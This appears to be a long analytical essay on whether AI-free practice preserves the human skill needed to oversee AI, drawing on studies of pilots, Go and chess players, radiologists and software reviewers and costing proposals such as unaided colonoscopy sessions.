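*Flying the Needles* reports less reassuring results from a test of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, who flew a precision approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than time since flight school did. Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, whereas this study measured how far pilots strayed from the ideal path. Both results could therefore be right if pilots lose precision well before they become dangerous.

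Pilots may not notice when their manual flying skills decline. Gillen (2010) had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation. The pilots believed they had kept a high degree of skill, but they performed below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate on all five. As working pilots, they had presumably been passing their regular checks.

The crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009 is the standard example of what can go wrong. Faulty airspeed readings led the automatic system to hand control to the crew, who stalled the aircraft over the Atlantic. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* treats the crash as a case of skill degradation. But the passage it quotes from the accident report blames "the absence of any training, at high altitude, in manual aeroplane handling", which is closer to never-skilling. More hand-flying near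 airports might not have helped, because an aircraft handles differently in the thin air at high altitude.

Some pilots avoid flying manually because they fear triggering an alert in the system that monitors their flight data, according to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025). Most participants in the survey it covers thought simulator training alone was not enough. A company that monitors its programmers' output could also discourage them from practising, because an hour of coding by hand would make their figures look worse.

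### Navigating by the stars

The US Navy let a machine-free skill, celestial navigation, lapse and then revived it. A sailor measures the height of the sun or stars above the horizon with a sextant and uses it to calculate the ship's position. The US Naval Academy dropped its demanding course in the subject in 1998, when satellite navigation (GPS) seemed to have made it obsolete, but brought some instruction back in the 2015–16 academic year, mainly for fear that an enemy could jam or hack GPS. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, because its students needed it to pass the Coast Guard's licensing exam.

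The Navy does not appear to have published any test of how well its officers can now use celestial navigation, or how long they remember it. The method requires a long sequence of mental steps, the kind of skill that faded fastest in pilots, so officers are unlikely to retain it for a whole career after a few classes at the academy. Teaching it does at least preserve knowledge of the method within the Navy. The gap in teaching was short enough that the Navy still had officers who had learned it, whereas after 50 years it would have had to start from books.

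Celestial navigation can also expose a false GPS position. A star sight is typically accurate to within a mile or two, and GPS to within a few metres. A star sight would therefore miss small GPS errors, but it could reveal that a fake signal had put the ship ten miles off course. A human check can be useful even when it is much less accurate than the machine, if it is independent of the machine and the error is large.

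### Go players after AlphaGo

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. The next year, a program stronger than any professional became freely available. Professionals have trained heavily with such programs ever since, but they must play their matches without them.

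In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, another superhuman program, to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move and after the move KataGo would have chosen. A move's score is 100 minus the difference between the two chances, in percentage points. If KataGo's move gave a 55% chance of winning and the player's gave 52%, the player's move would score 97.

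The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Shin and colleagues also looked at the first move in each game that led to a sequence no professional in their data had played before. These novel moves used to score about 0.6 points lower than others. After superhuman programs arrived, novel moves improved by about 1.1 points and other moves by about 0.6, which nearly closed the gap.

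Memorising the program's moves could explain some of this improvement, but not all of it. About 60% of moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21 almost every game has reached a position that neither player could have memorised. Players also responded better when their opponent left the program's recommended sequence.

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found a similar improvement in 749,190 moves that 1,241 professionals played from 2015 to 2019. Before the public release of a superhuman program, the average move reduced a player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's best move. Afterwards the loss was about 1.7 points, roughly 30% smaller. Players made fewer serious errors, and younger players improved most.

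Neither study had a comparison group of professionals without access to the programs. Both also used a program to rate the moves, so they partly measure how much human play has come to resemble a machine's. But these programs easily beat the best humans, and Choi and colleagues found that higher-rated moves led to more wins. The programs are by far the most likely cause of the improvement, because it came suddenly after decades of little change.

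### Train with the machine, compete without it

Go professionals improved with a machine that would always give them the answer, while the Turkish pupils who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot did worse once they had to work without it. The professionals already had years of skill. They also knew they would soon play alone against opponents who had studied just as hard, so copying the program's moves without understanding them would have done them little good.

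Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, found that access to early chess computers, which were much weaker than today's, improved people's play, mainly by giving them a training partner when human ones were scarce. The study used data on more than 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games, and relied on the fact that chess computers reached Western Europe from 1977 but the Soviet Union only from 1989. It also found that players who trained with computers did not learn to exploit typically human mistakes, because the computers did not make them. Similarly, reviewers who oversee AI may be poorly prepared for the kinds of mistake it makes if they have practised only on human work.

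The ban works only if organisers enforce it. The International Chess Federation forbids players to carry phones in the playing area without permission, and arbiters can search players and their bags. Officials also check players' moves against an engine's choices for suspiciously close matches. In 2019 the grandmaster Igors Rausis was caught with a phone in a toilet during a tournament, and the federation later banned him for six years and took away his title. Online games are harder to police. In 2020 the Korean Go association suspended Kim Eun-ji, a 13-year-old professional, for a year after she used AI in an online game.

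Cheating is unlikely to explain much of the improvement in Go. Many matches moved online during the pandemic, which could have affected the last two years of Shin and colleagues' data, but play had already improved by then, and Choi and colleagues' data end in 2019.

Pilots and professional players work under conditions that few of today's AI-free zones share:

| | How often they work unaided | How they discover mistakes | What they risk if their skill slips |
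|---|---|---|---|
| Go and chess professionals | Every competitive game | They lose, and can check every move with a program afterwards | Games, ranking and income |
| Airline captains | Most take-offs and landings, plus simulator sessions | Instructors and flight data | Their qualification to fly |
| Judges under Quebec's guidelines | Every decision | Appeals, in some cases | Having more rulings overturned |
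| Doctors on days without polyp software | Depends on the clinic | Rarely, because nobody sees the missed polyp | Little, unless the clinic tracks unaided results |

Go has the best conditions of these for keeping up a skill, partly because spectators want to watch people compete without AI and sponsors pay for it. A hospital's patients want an accurate diagnosis, so a hospital that has its doctors practice without AI gives up money or accuracy now for a benefit that may come years later. Airlines face a similar trade-off, but the regulator imposes the checks on their competitors too. A software company that had its engineers write code by hand one day a week would bear the expense alone.

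### Could these players supervise the machine?

Go professionals have improved, but they are still much weaker than the programs. If a professional and a program disagree about an ordinary move, the professional is usually wrong. A team of the two would play worse if the professional overruled the program whenever its move looked odd.

Chess provides more direct evidence because some tournaments let people play with an engine's help, which is called centaur chess. *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) followed 112 people who played both with and without engines. In ordinary games, a rating advantage of 183 points raised a player's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points, but in centaur games ratings made almost no difference.

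Some people were still better at centaur chess than others. A player whose past centaur results were one standard deviation better was about 8 percentage points more likely to win. But this ability had no clear relationship with ordinary chess skill. Krakowski and colleagues think it involves choosing and tuning the engine and preparing its databases, though they found no explanation from players of exactly what the human contributes.

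These results give some reason to doubt the third link in the argument for AI-free zones, that unaided practice trains the skill needed for oversight. However, the average player in the study was an amateur rated about 1,800, working with an engine rated above 3,100. A reviewer closer to the AI's level might benefit more from their own expertise. Krakowski and colleagues also measured who won, not who noticed the engine's errors. Strong engines make so few errors that even an excellent supervisor would rarely change the result.

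Human skill can matter again when a program has a serious weakness. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, the program that Shin and colleagues had used to judge professionals. Pelrine slowly surrounded a large group of its stones while drawing its moves elsewhere on the board, and KataGo failed to detect a danger that a human player would have spotted fairly easily. But Pelrine had learned the tactic from researchers who had trained another program to search for KataGo's weaknesses.

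## Do more skilled people oversee AI better?

Someone who checks an AI system can correct its mistakes, but can also overrule it when it is right. An expert should catch more of the mistakes and raise fewer false alarms. Results from chess and Go cast some doubt on this, but those players would be checking programs far stronger than themselves. Radiology provides a more direct test, because researchers have deliberately given radiologists wrong AI advice and compared beginners with experts.

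### When does a checker reduce errors?

Suppose an AI system gets a fraction e of its outputs wrong and a person reviews all of them. The person's hit rate, h, is the share of the AI's errors that they catch and correct. Their false-alarm rate, f, is the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly overrule. The errors left at the end are the ones the person missed plus the ones they introduced:

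final error rate = e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

Without the person, the error rate would be e. Checking therefore reduces errors only if eh is greater than (1 − e)f.

A reviewer who catches 60% of an AI's errors but wrongly overrules 2% of its correct outputs lowers the error rate only if the AI is wrong more than about 3.2% of the time. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, 1,000 outputs contain 50 errors. The reviewer fixes 30 of them but spoils 19 of the 950 correct outputs, so the error rate falls to 3.9%. If the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, the reviewer fixes six of the ten errors but spoils about 20 correct outputs, so the error rate rises to about 2.4%. The break-even AI error rate is f/(h + f), where h is the share of errors the reviewer catches and f is the share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly overrules.

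In the second case, the reviewer is as accurate as before, but the AI has improved, so there are fewer errors to fix and more correct outputs to spoil. People who oversee a system that keeps improving must therefore become more accurate, or object less often, to remain useful.

This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they seldom are. An engineer who wrongly blocks a software release may set the company back a day, while one who approves a serious security flaw may expose millions of people's medical records. In the 1% example, the reviewer increases the number of errors but still does more good than harm if the average AI error is at least 3.3 times as harmful as a needless correction.

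The share of severe errors that people catch then matters most, and it may be very different from the average for all errors. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms about large calcium deposits but only 21% of those about benign masses. Severe errors are also often rare, and people tend to miss things they rarely see. The vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe made this point about breast screening, where perhaps 0.4% of patients have the disease, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2025). Experiments in which the AI is often wrong may therefore overstate the share of errors the same people would catch at work.

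A reviewer's skill is also different from their willingness to object. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use signal detection theory to distinguish between sensitivity (how well someone can tell errors from correct outputs) and response bias (how readily they report an error). On the theory's simplest assumptions, the reviewer in the example could become more reluctant to object, with no change in skill, and catch 28% of errors while overruling only 0.2% of correct outputs. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the final error rate would then be about 0.9% instead of 2.4%. But the 72% of errors this reviewer missed might include the disastrous ones.

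### Radiologists given wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the very experienced ones were right 45.5% of the time and the inexperienced ones 19.8%.

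Training made a larger difference in Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. Twenty radiology residents read written reports of 15 fictional breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Residents in their first three years recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. Advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast radiology, did so in 90.7% of cases when the estimate was right and 89.3% when it was wrong.

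These results give rough values for h and f, and so for how often the AI would have to be wrong before the doctor's checking reduced the number of errors:

| Doctors | Wrong advice corrected (h) | Correct advice overruled (f) | Checking helps if the AI is wrong more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: inexperienced | 20% | 20% | 51% of the time |
| Moderately experienced | 25% | 19% | 43% |
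| Very experienced | 46% | 18% | 28% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: early-stage | 45% | 23% | 33% |
| Advanced | 89% | 9% | 9% |

More experienced doctors did better on both measures in both studies, which is good evidence for the third link, that people practise the skill oversight needs. But even the advanced residents would add errors to the work of an AI that was wrong 5% of the time. That is probably too pessimistic about real clinics, partly because choosing a neighbouring category on the BI-RADS scale counts as an error in the first study even if the patient would get the same care.

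The advanced residents' result may also overstate how well they catch AI errors. The wrong risk estimates differed from the right ones by a median of 41 percentage points, so someone who understood the report could easily see that something was wrong. The residents also read descriptions of images, not the images themselves. Neither study tested the doctors without AI, so some of the errors they missed may have been on difficult cases they would have got wrong anyway.

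Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, did make that comparison. Ten breast screening readers from Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided and then again with AI at least six weeks later. In the 14 cases where the AI had missed the cancer, the median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. Eye-tracking showed that they fixed their gaze on points in these images slightly less often with AI.

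These readers had the skill to find most of the cancers, but many stopped using it when the AI found nothing. More practice without AI might not have helped, because they had already shown they could do the task unaided. But when the AI raised a false alarm, the readers did better with it than without it, correctly clearing 39% of patients instead of 21%. The reason is unclear, though the AI's low suspicion scores may have reassured them.

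Experience seems to protect people better against an AI's false alarms. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine radiologists look for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, with and without AI. At places the AI had wrongly marked, the three inexperienced readers were certain there was no aneurysm in 63% of readings without AI but only 23% with it. The three very experienced readers were certain in 63% of readings with or without AI. The inexperienced readers also found every real aneurysm with AI, compared with 69% without it, so banning it for them would have meant more missed aneurysms.

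False alarms matter because aneurysms are rare. About 2% of people have one, so for every 1,000 people scanned, an AI that was right about 95% of healthy people and 95% of those with an aneurysm would raise 49 false alarms and correctly flag 19 people.

### What experts get wrong

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) tested 140 radiologists on 15 kinds of chest X-ray finding. Neither years of experience, specialist training nor accuracy without AI reliably predicted how much a radiologist gained from AI. The AI's errors had a much stronger influence on that gain.

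Yu and colleagues found no tendency for weaker radiologists to gain more from AI when they measured skill and benefit on separate cases. Weaker radiologists had appeared to gain the most when both were measured on the same cases, because a radiologist who happens to do badly on some cases will usually do better on the next attempt, with or without AI.

Yu and colleagues' result doesn't necessarily weaken the argument for AI-free zones, because they measured how much AI changed each radiologist's accuracy, not how accurate each one was with AI. If AI helps strong and weak radiologists about equally, those who are better without it will still be better with it. Keeping up their unaided skill would then be worthwhile, even though it wouldn't make them any better at using AI.

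Experts can also be too quick to dismiss good advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to dismiss correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. In education, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) similarly found that novices followed the AI more often than experienced tutors did, even when it was wrong. The novices still made more correct decisions overall because the AI was usually right. In terms of the formula, the tutors' higher f lost them more correct decisions than their higher h gained.

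### When the AI is better than the person

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two. Adding the AI improved performance by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but adding people reduced performance by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better.

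One of the experiments compared several tasks using the same interface, the same participant pool and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People who classified birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which means they corrected at least 63% of its errors. People who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so the AI would have been more accurate alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

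The bird result supports the third link, but it also suggests the link weakens as AI improves. AI-free practice can keep a radiologist or programmer as good as they are now. If the AI becomes better than they are at the whole task, that skill may no longer be enough to oversee it, unless they have information it lacks or an independent way to check its work.

Those experiments ended in 2023, before most people worked with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 more recent papers, almost none of which were in the first review. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. The agents did nearly all the reading and data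 extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, but the result is close to their earlier one, which they obtained by hand.

Neither review provides much evidence about rare disasters, because the experiments mostly measured average performance, and someone who rejected only one catastrophic output would barely change the average. The results are evidence against having people second-guess every decision of a system that performs better than they do. The 2026 review found better results when people and AI did different parts of the task, though it could not show that dividing the work was the cause.

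### Do oversight rules give false comfort?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Green argues that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore do harm by making flawed systems look safe enough to adopt. For example, a benefits agency whose software wrongly flags people as fraudsters can answer its critics by saying that a caseworker makes the final decision, and the caseworker gets the blame when something goes wrong.

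Skill alone doesn't answer this objection, because a well-trained caseworker might make the software look even more respectable while still catching few of its mistakes. Green would instead require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using it at all, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and win public approval.

Green's demand for evidence seems right, and h and f are a good place to start. The European Union's data protection supervisor similarly treats oversight as effective only if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes" (EDPS, 2025). But the evidence from radiology is less bleak than the first part of Green's argument suggests, since some doctors corrected most of the wrong advice they saw. Removing the caseworker also wouldn't fix the benefits software. Green's argument is strongest where an agency has never measured whether its overseers catch any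 errors.

Experts in other fields over-rely on AI too. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed code was correct if it passed its automated tests, and treated an AI agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examined security fixes that AI agents had proposed for open-source software. Reviewers often accepted changes with well-known weaknesses but rejected others over minor issues. This suggests a low h and a high f, although the study did not compare novice reviewers with experienced ones.

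Skilled people can miss AI errors if they don't check for them. R Street Institute's *Due Processing* blames automation bias for the error-filled rulings that two American federal judges withdrew in 2025, although both drafts had apparently skipped the usual checks. A judge can easily recognise an invented quotation by looking it up.

### Authority, time and interface

The share of AI errors an overseer prevents depends on time and the ability to persuade others, as well as skill. Suppose a reviewer has time to read half of an AI's outputs properly, notices 60% of the errors in those, and persuades a manager to act on 80% of the errors they notice. The reviewer prevents 24% of all the errors (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8). Training the reviewer to notice 90% of the errors in what they read would raise this to 36%, but giving them enough time to read everything would raise it to 48%.

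Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it. Even people with formal authority may not feel free to use it. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up the AI's findings for legal reasons, even if they doubted those findings. A hospital could reduce that pressure by making clear that it would support a doctor who documented a good reason for disagreeing with the AI.

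Software reviewers are already short of time. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined AI-written changes to popular open-source projects. Of the nearly 13,000 changes with a recorded review, 59% were reviewed only by AI agents. Some people may have read the code without leaving a comment, but if nobody did, the skill of the project's human reviewers made no difference.

Skilled reviewing may also take longer. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) followed 20 professionals as they worked with AI. Experts more often broke the task into parts, steered the AI and reviewed its work critically, while novices more often copied its output and checked it only superficially. The ways of working that preserved people's understanding tended to leave more of the task unfinished, so a company that judges staff by output would penalise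 the better overseers.

The design of the interface can matter as much as experience. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study, led by the radiologist Filippo Pesapane, in which six breast radiologists received AI advice, 30% of it secretly changed. When the AI's wrong advice came first, the least experienced pair followed it in 41.7% of cases and the most experienced pair in 30.0%. With heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI, the least experienced pair followed it in 20.0% of cases, less often than the most experienced pair did without heatmaps.

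But everyone used the heatmaps in the last of three sessions, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Explanations have not helped consistently in other studies. They made no significant difference in the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, though in the 2026 update people gained more from AI that gave explanations. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations sometimes make people trust wrong advice more.

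Having people reach their own judgement before they see the AI's is another popular safeguard, and Quebec's checklist for judges includes it. It helped little in Pesapane's study. Radiologists who had made a first reading still changed a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 33.9% of the altered cases, hardly less than the 36.1% who followed wrong advice when they saw it first. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but a first reading clearly didn't stop radiologists from adopting the AI's errors.

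### AI that helps people check

A second AI can search for errors and point to the evidence, leaving a person to decide whether each error is real. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested this on default judgment cases from the Los Angeles courts. A court can grant a default judgment when the person being sued doesn't respond, so nobody on the other side can point out mistakes. An audit of 188 debt cases found that 4% had defects so serious that the court should not have granted the judgment.

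The researchers built an assistant that checks each case against a list of legal requirements and cites the relevant documents. Reviewers who used it were about 26% faster on the average requirement. On the requirements that needed the most searching, the assistant reduced errors by up to 62%. The citations probably matter a great deal, because it is much easier to confirm that a date on page 40 is wrong than to find the error in the first place. The task also suited AI, since the requirements were fixed in advance and the answers were in the documents.

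AI critics can also raise false alarms. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code, and tested it alone and with human reviewers. The teams caught about as many bugs as the model alone but reported fewer imaginary ones. Filtering out false alarms seems a more realistic role for a human expert than finding every mistake, though the expert still needs to understand the code well enough to dismiss a convincing but mistaken criticism.

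AI reviewers can also miss errors that can't be recognized from the code alone. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) gave them programs that broke the conventions of a particular trade, such as a tax calculation that charged a flat rate instead of using brackets. They caught between 0% and 100% of the errors, depending on the program. One program used the wrong method to estimate interest rates between two known points. In all five attempts, the reviewer focused on whether the data were sorted and declared the program correct. The detection rate still ranged from 0% to 100% when the reviewers used models from different companies.

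Someone who works with interest rates might spot that error immediately, even if they were a mediocre programmer. They could also write the convention down as a specification (a precise statement of what the program should do) and have automated tests check every later version against it.

### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematicians and some software engineers can have a computer check a complete proof. They write the claim in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step of the proof follows from the rules. If the program works properly, it rejects any false step, however persuasive, so nobody has to read thousands of lines of argument or judge whether the AI that wrote them is reliable.

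People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches what they meant. Suppose an engineer asks an AI for a program that sorts a list, but specifies only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and the AI can prove that it does. The engineer must also require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. Mathematicians can make similar mistakes. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, so the computer will accept a valid proof of a worthless result.

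Checking the statement is usually much less work than checking the proof, but it takes a different skill. The engineer has to know what the program is for, think of cases the specification leaves out, and read formal definitions carefully. Writing sorting programs by hand would only partly train this skill. It might be more useful to give engineers incomplete specifications and have them look for a bad program that would pass.

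Formal checking also works only for claims that people can state precisely. An engineer can specify that a program never reveals one customer's records to another, but a judge can't write a complete formal definition of a credible witness, and a radiologist can't prove that a shadow is harmless. In those jobs, a person still has to examine the evidence and decide whether the AI is wrong.

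## What would an AI-free zone need in order to preserve oversight skill, and what would it cost?

Institutions created most of today's AI-free zones to certify students, protect manuscripts or keep judges accountable. A zone meant to preserve the skill of overseeing AI would have to meet four requirements:

1. It covers the work that overseers do, such as finding errors and judging evidence.
2. Practice continues throughout a career.
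3. Somebody measures unaided performance.
4. The people who keep the skill get oversight posts, with enough time and authority to act on what they find.

To meet the first requirement, a zone for software reviewers should have them look for faults in unfamiliar code without asking an AI where they are. The code can be AI-written, because the ban is on help with checking. Writing programs by hand would give reviewers less practice at finding faults. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a set of guidelines for sonographers, who take ultrasound scans, similarly warns that trainees who learn anatomy and measurement only with AI may never be able to recognise when it is wrong. The guidelines found no direct evidence of deskilling among sonographers, however.

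An institution can't tell whether its staff are practising enough unless it measures their skill. Trials of new tools seldom provide this information. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combined randomised trials of polyp-detection software, all of which measured the doctors only while the software was on.

A fixed pass mark could also miss a decline among the most skilled people. In the Polish colonoscopy study, detection fell more at clinics that started with higher rates, according to The Hospitalist. Some of that difference may be chance. But a doctor whose detection rate fell from 40% to 30% would still meet a 25% minimum, so hospitals should compare doctors with their own earlier results.

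The fourth requirement is mostly a matter of management. A software company could let engineers approve a release only if they had recently passed an unaided review test, and could limit how much code each of them reviews in a day.

### The gap after graduation

Most AI-free zones in education end when people qualify, but lawyers, programmers and accountants learn much of their judgement in their first few jobs, by doing routine work that someone senior corrects. Harker (2026), in *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along*, argues that juniors' routine work used to cover part of the cost of teaching them, and that AI has cut this subsidy. If AI does that work more cheaply, an employer has less reason to pay for the teaching, especially when a competitor can hire the junior as soon as they are useful.

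Young Americans seem to be getting fewer of these jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering millions of workers. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other occupations grew by about 10%. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks.

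Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the whole gap. It shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. It is also larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used survey data and found almost no change in the rate at which young people without a job moved into the most exposed occupations, but its estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of about a quarter. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites one study in which firms that adopted AI slowed junior hiring, and another in which AI was not the main reason for a decline in early-career employment in Denmark.

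AI has probably reduced junior hiring in some occupations, but the size of the reduction is uncertain. None of these studies measured what juniors learn. A firm could hire half as many juniors and train them better than before, or hire as many as ever and have them spend all day pasting in AI output.

Employers may also give oversight to the people least ready for it. In *9 in 10 HR leaders believe AI will create new entry-level roles*, Hale (2026) reports that 94% of human resources leaders expect AI to create entry-level jobs centred on managing and supervising it. In the radiology experiments, the least experienced doctors were the most likely to accept wrong advice. In *The professional judgment gap*, Runyon (2026) reports that Hidenori Tanaka, who leads an AI research group at Harvard and NTT Research, wants companies to redesign entry-level jobs so that they still build judgement. A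 law firm could, for example, have a junior research a question unaided, compare the result with the AI's memo, and go through the differences with a partner.

### Four proposals

| Proposal | Does practice continue through a career? | Does it measure unaided performance? | Evidence on lasting skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A certificate before using AI | Only if people have to renew it | Yes, but once | No trial reported |
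| AI-free learning labs | No, they serve students | Only if teachers test the students | One planned pilot, no results |
| Unaided sessions in clinical rotas | Yes | Yes, if the clinic records them separately | Conflicting studies without random assignment |
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Yes, in every case | Yes | No long-term trial reported |

*Before College Students Use AI, They Should Prove They Don't Need It* (Velinov, 2026) proposes a "Human Intelligence Certificate" that students would earn at the start of every degree. They would spend a month working largely without screens, reading cases, arguing both sides of a question and defending their conclusions in person. Those who passed supervised tests could then use AI however they liked, and the rest would get more training and another attempt.

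Much of this is close to what overseers do, because students would have to find weak assumptions and unsupported claims. But a month of general reasoning won't teach anyone to find a security flaw or a tumour, and a student who passed at 18 might do nothing unaided for the next four years. Velinov compares the certificate to pilots' proof that they can fly without the autopilot, but airline pilots have to prove this repeatedly.

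In medicine, *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues) sets out what the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy says doctors should know before they use AI. Of the experts who voted, 93% agreed that doctors need basic competence in standard procedures first. Mori and colleagues acknowledge that no study directly supports this, and they make no recommendation about when trainees should start using AI. *Training future endoscopists* suggests setting clear benchmarks for finding polyps unaided, then introducing the software gradually.

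A strict rule of this kind could deprive beginners of useful training. *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* reports a study in which people practised robot-assisted stitching of kidney wounds while an AI system showed them the path an expert's instruments would take. In three assessments without guidance during the training, these people did better than the control group, and by the final assessment they led on six key measures. So AI can build unaided skill, at least when it demonstrates a movement that the learner still has to make.

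A Spanish professor at Wake Forest University has proposed AI-free "human intelligence labs", modelled on the language labs where students used to practise listening and speaking. Instructors could require students to write essays or solve problem sets there. Staff at Colgate University are planning a similar pilot, called Tech-Free Work Spaces. A ban on AI would be easier to enforce in a lab than on homework. Employers could run labs too, but engineers with deadlines would rarely use them unless the company set aside the time.

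Clinical rotas that include sessions without AI come closest to providing practice throughout a career. Marchi and Corbetta surveyed lung specialists and found support for a minimum number of procedures without AI. They cite the US Federal Aviation Administration as a precedent, but its guidance on manual flying sets no minimum. Nobody has established the right number for doctors either, and the Polish and Japanese studies of doctors who worked both with and without AI produced conflicting results.

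A hospital could start with an arbitrary number, such as one session in ten, and adjust it as results come in. Mori and colleagues recommend monitoring detection before, during and after the introduction of AI. They suggest that a hospital might withdraw the software if it has unwanted effects, and also suggest a period without it to see how it has affected doctors' abilities.

### Judging first

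The cheapest proposal is to have people record their own answer before they see the AI's. A radiologist would get practice on every scan, and the patient would still benefit from the AI. The hospital would also collect a continuous record of unaided performance. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) shows how this can work in an ordinary job. Workers gave an initial answer, saw the AI's recommendation and then gave a final answer, so the researchers could measure accuracy with and without the AI.

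Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer does less to stop people accepting its errors. Radiologists in Filippo Pesapane's study often gave up a correct first reading when the AI disagreed. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 cases in which people's first answer differed from the AI's. People who were more confident in their answer were less likely to switch, even after the researchers allowed for whether the person or the AI was right. Confidence may protect people from bad advice but also make them reject good advice. However, this was an exploratory analysis of only 27 people, and everyone answered first, so it doesn't show whether answering first made a difference.

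People may also defer to the AI less if their employer can see how often they do so. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, workers accepted about 14% fewer recommendations when a human resources evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI. A hospital would do better to judge radiologists on their accuracy than on how often they overrule the AI.

The answer a reviewer gives before seeing the AI's must also be a serious attempt. A busy reviewer who knows the AI's answer is one click away may enter a guess. Judging before seeing the AI's answer suits a scan or a contract better than a colonoscopy, in which the doctor and the software search the same live video.

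### What 200 unaided colonoscopies might cost

Suppose a clinic's less experienced doctors do 1,000 colonoscopies a year and the clinic has them do 200 without AI. In the Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues, such doctors' detection rate for polyps of 5 mm or more rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software. If that difference applied here, the expected cost would be:

200 × (0.395 − 0.319) ≈ 15 patients

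The clinic would find polyps in about 380 patients instead of 395, missing one patient for every 13 procedures done unaided. A rough calculation from the trial's wide confidence interval puts the number missed between about 5 and 29. Most polyps never become cancer, so the number of people seriously harmed would be far below 15, but the clinic would be accepting some risk to today's patients for the sake of later ones.

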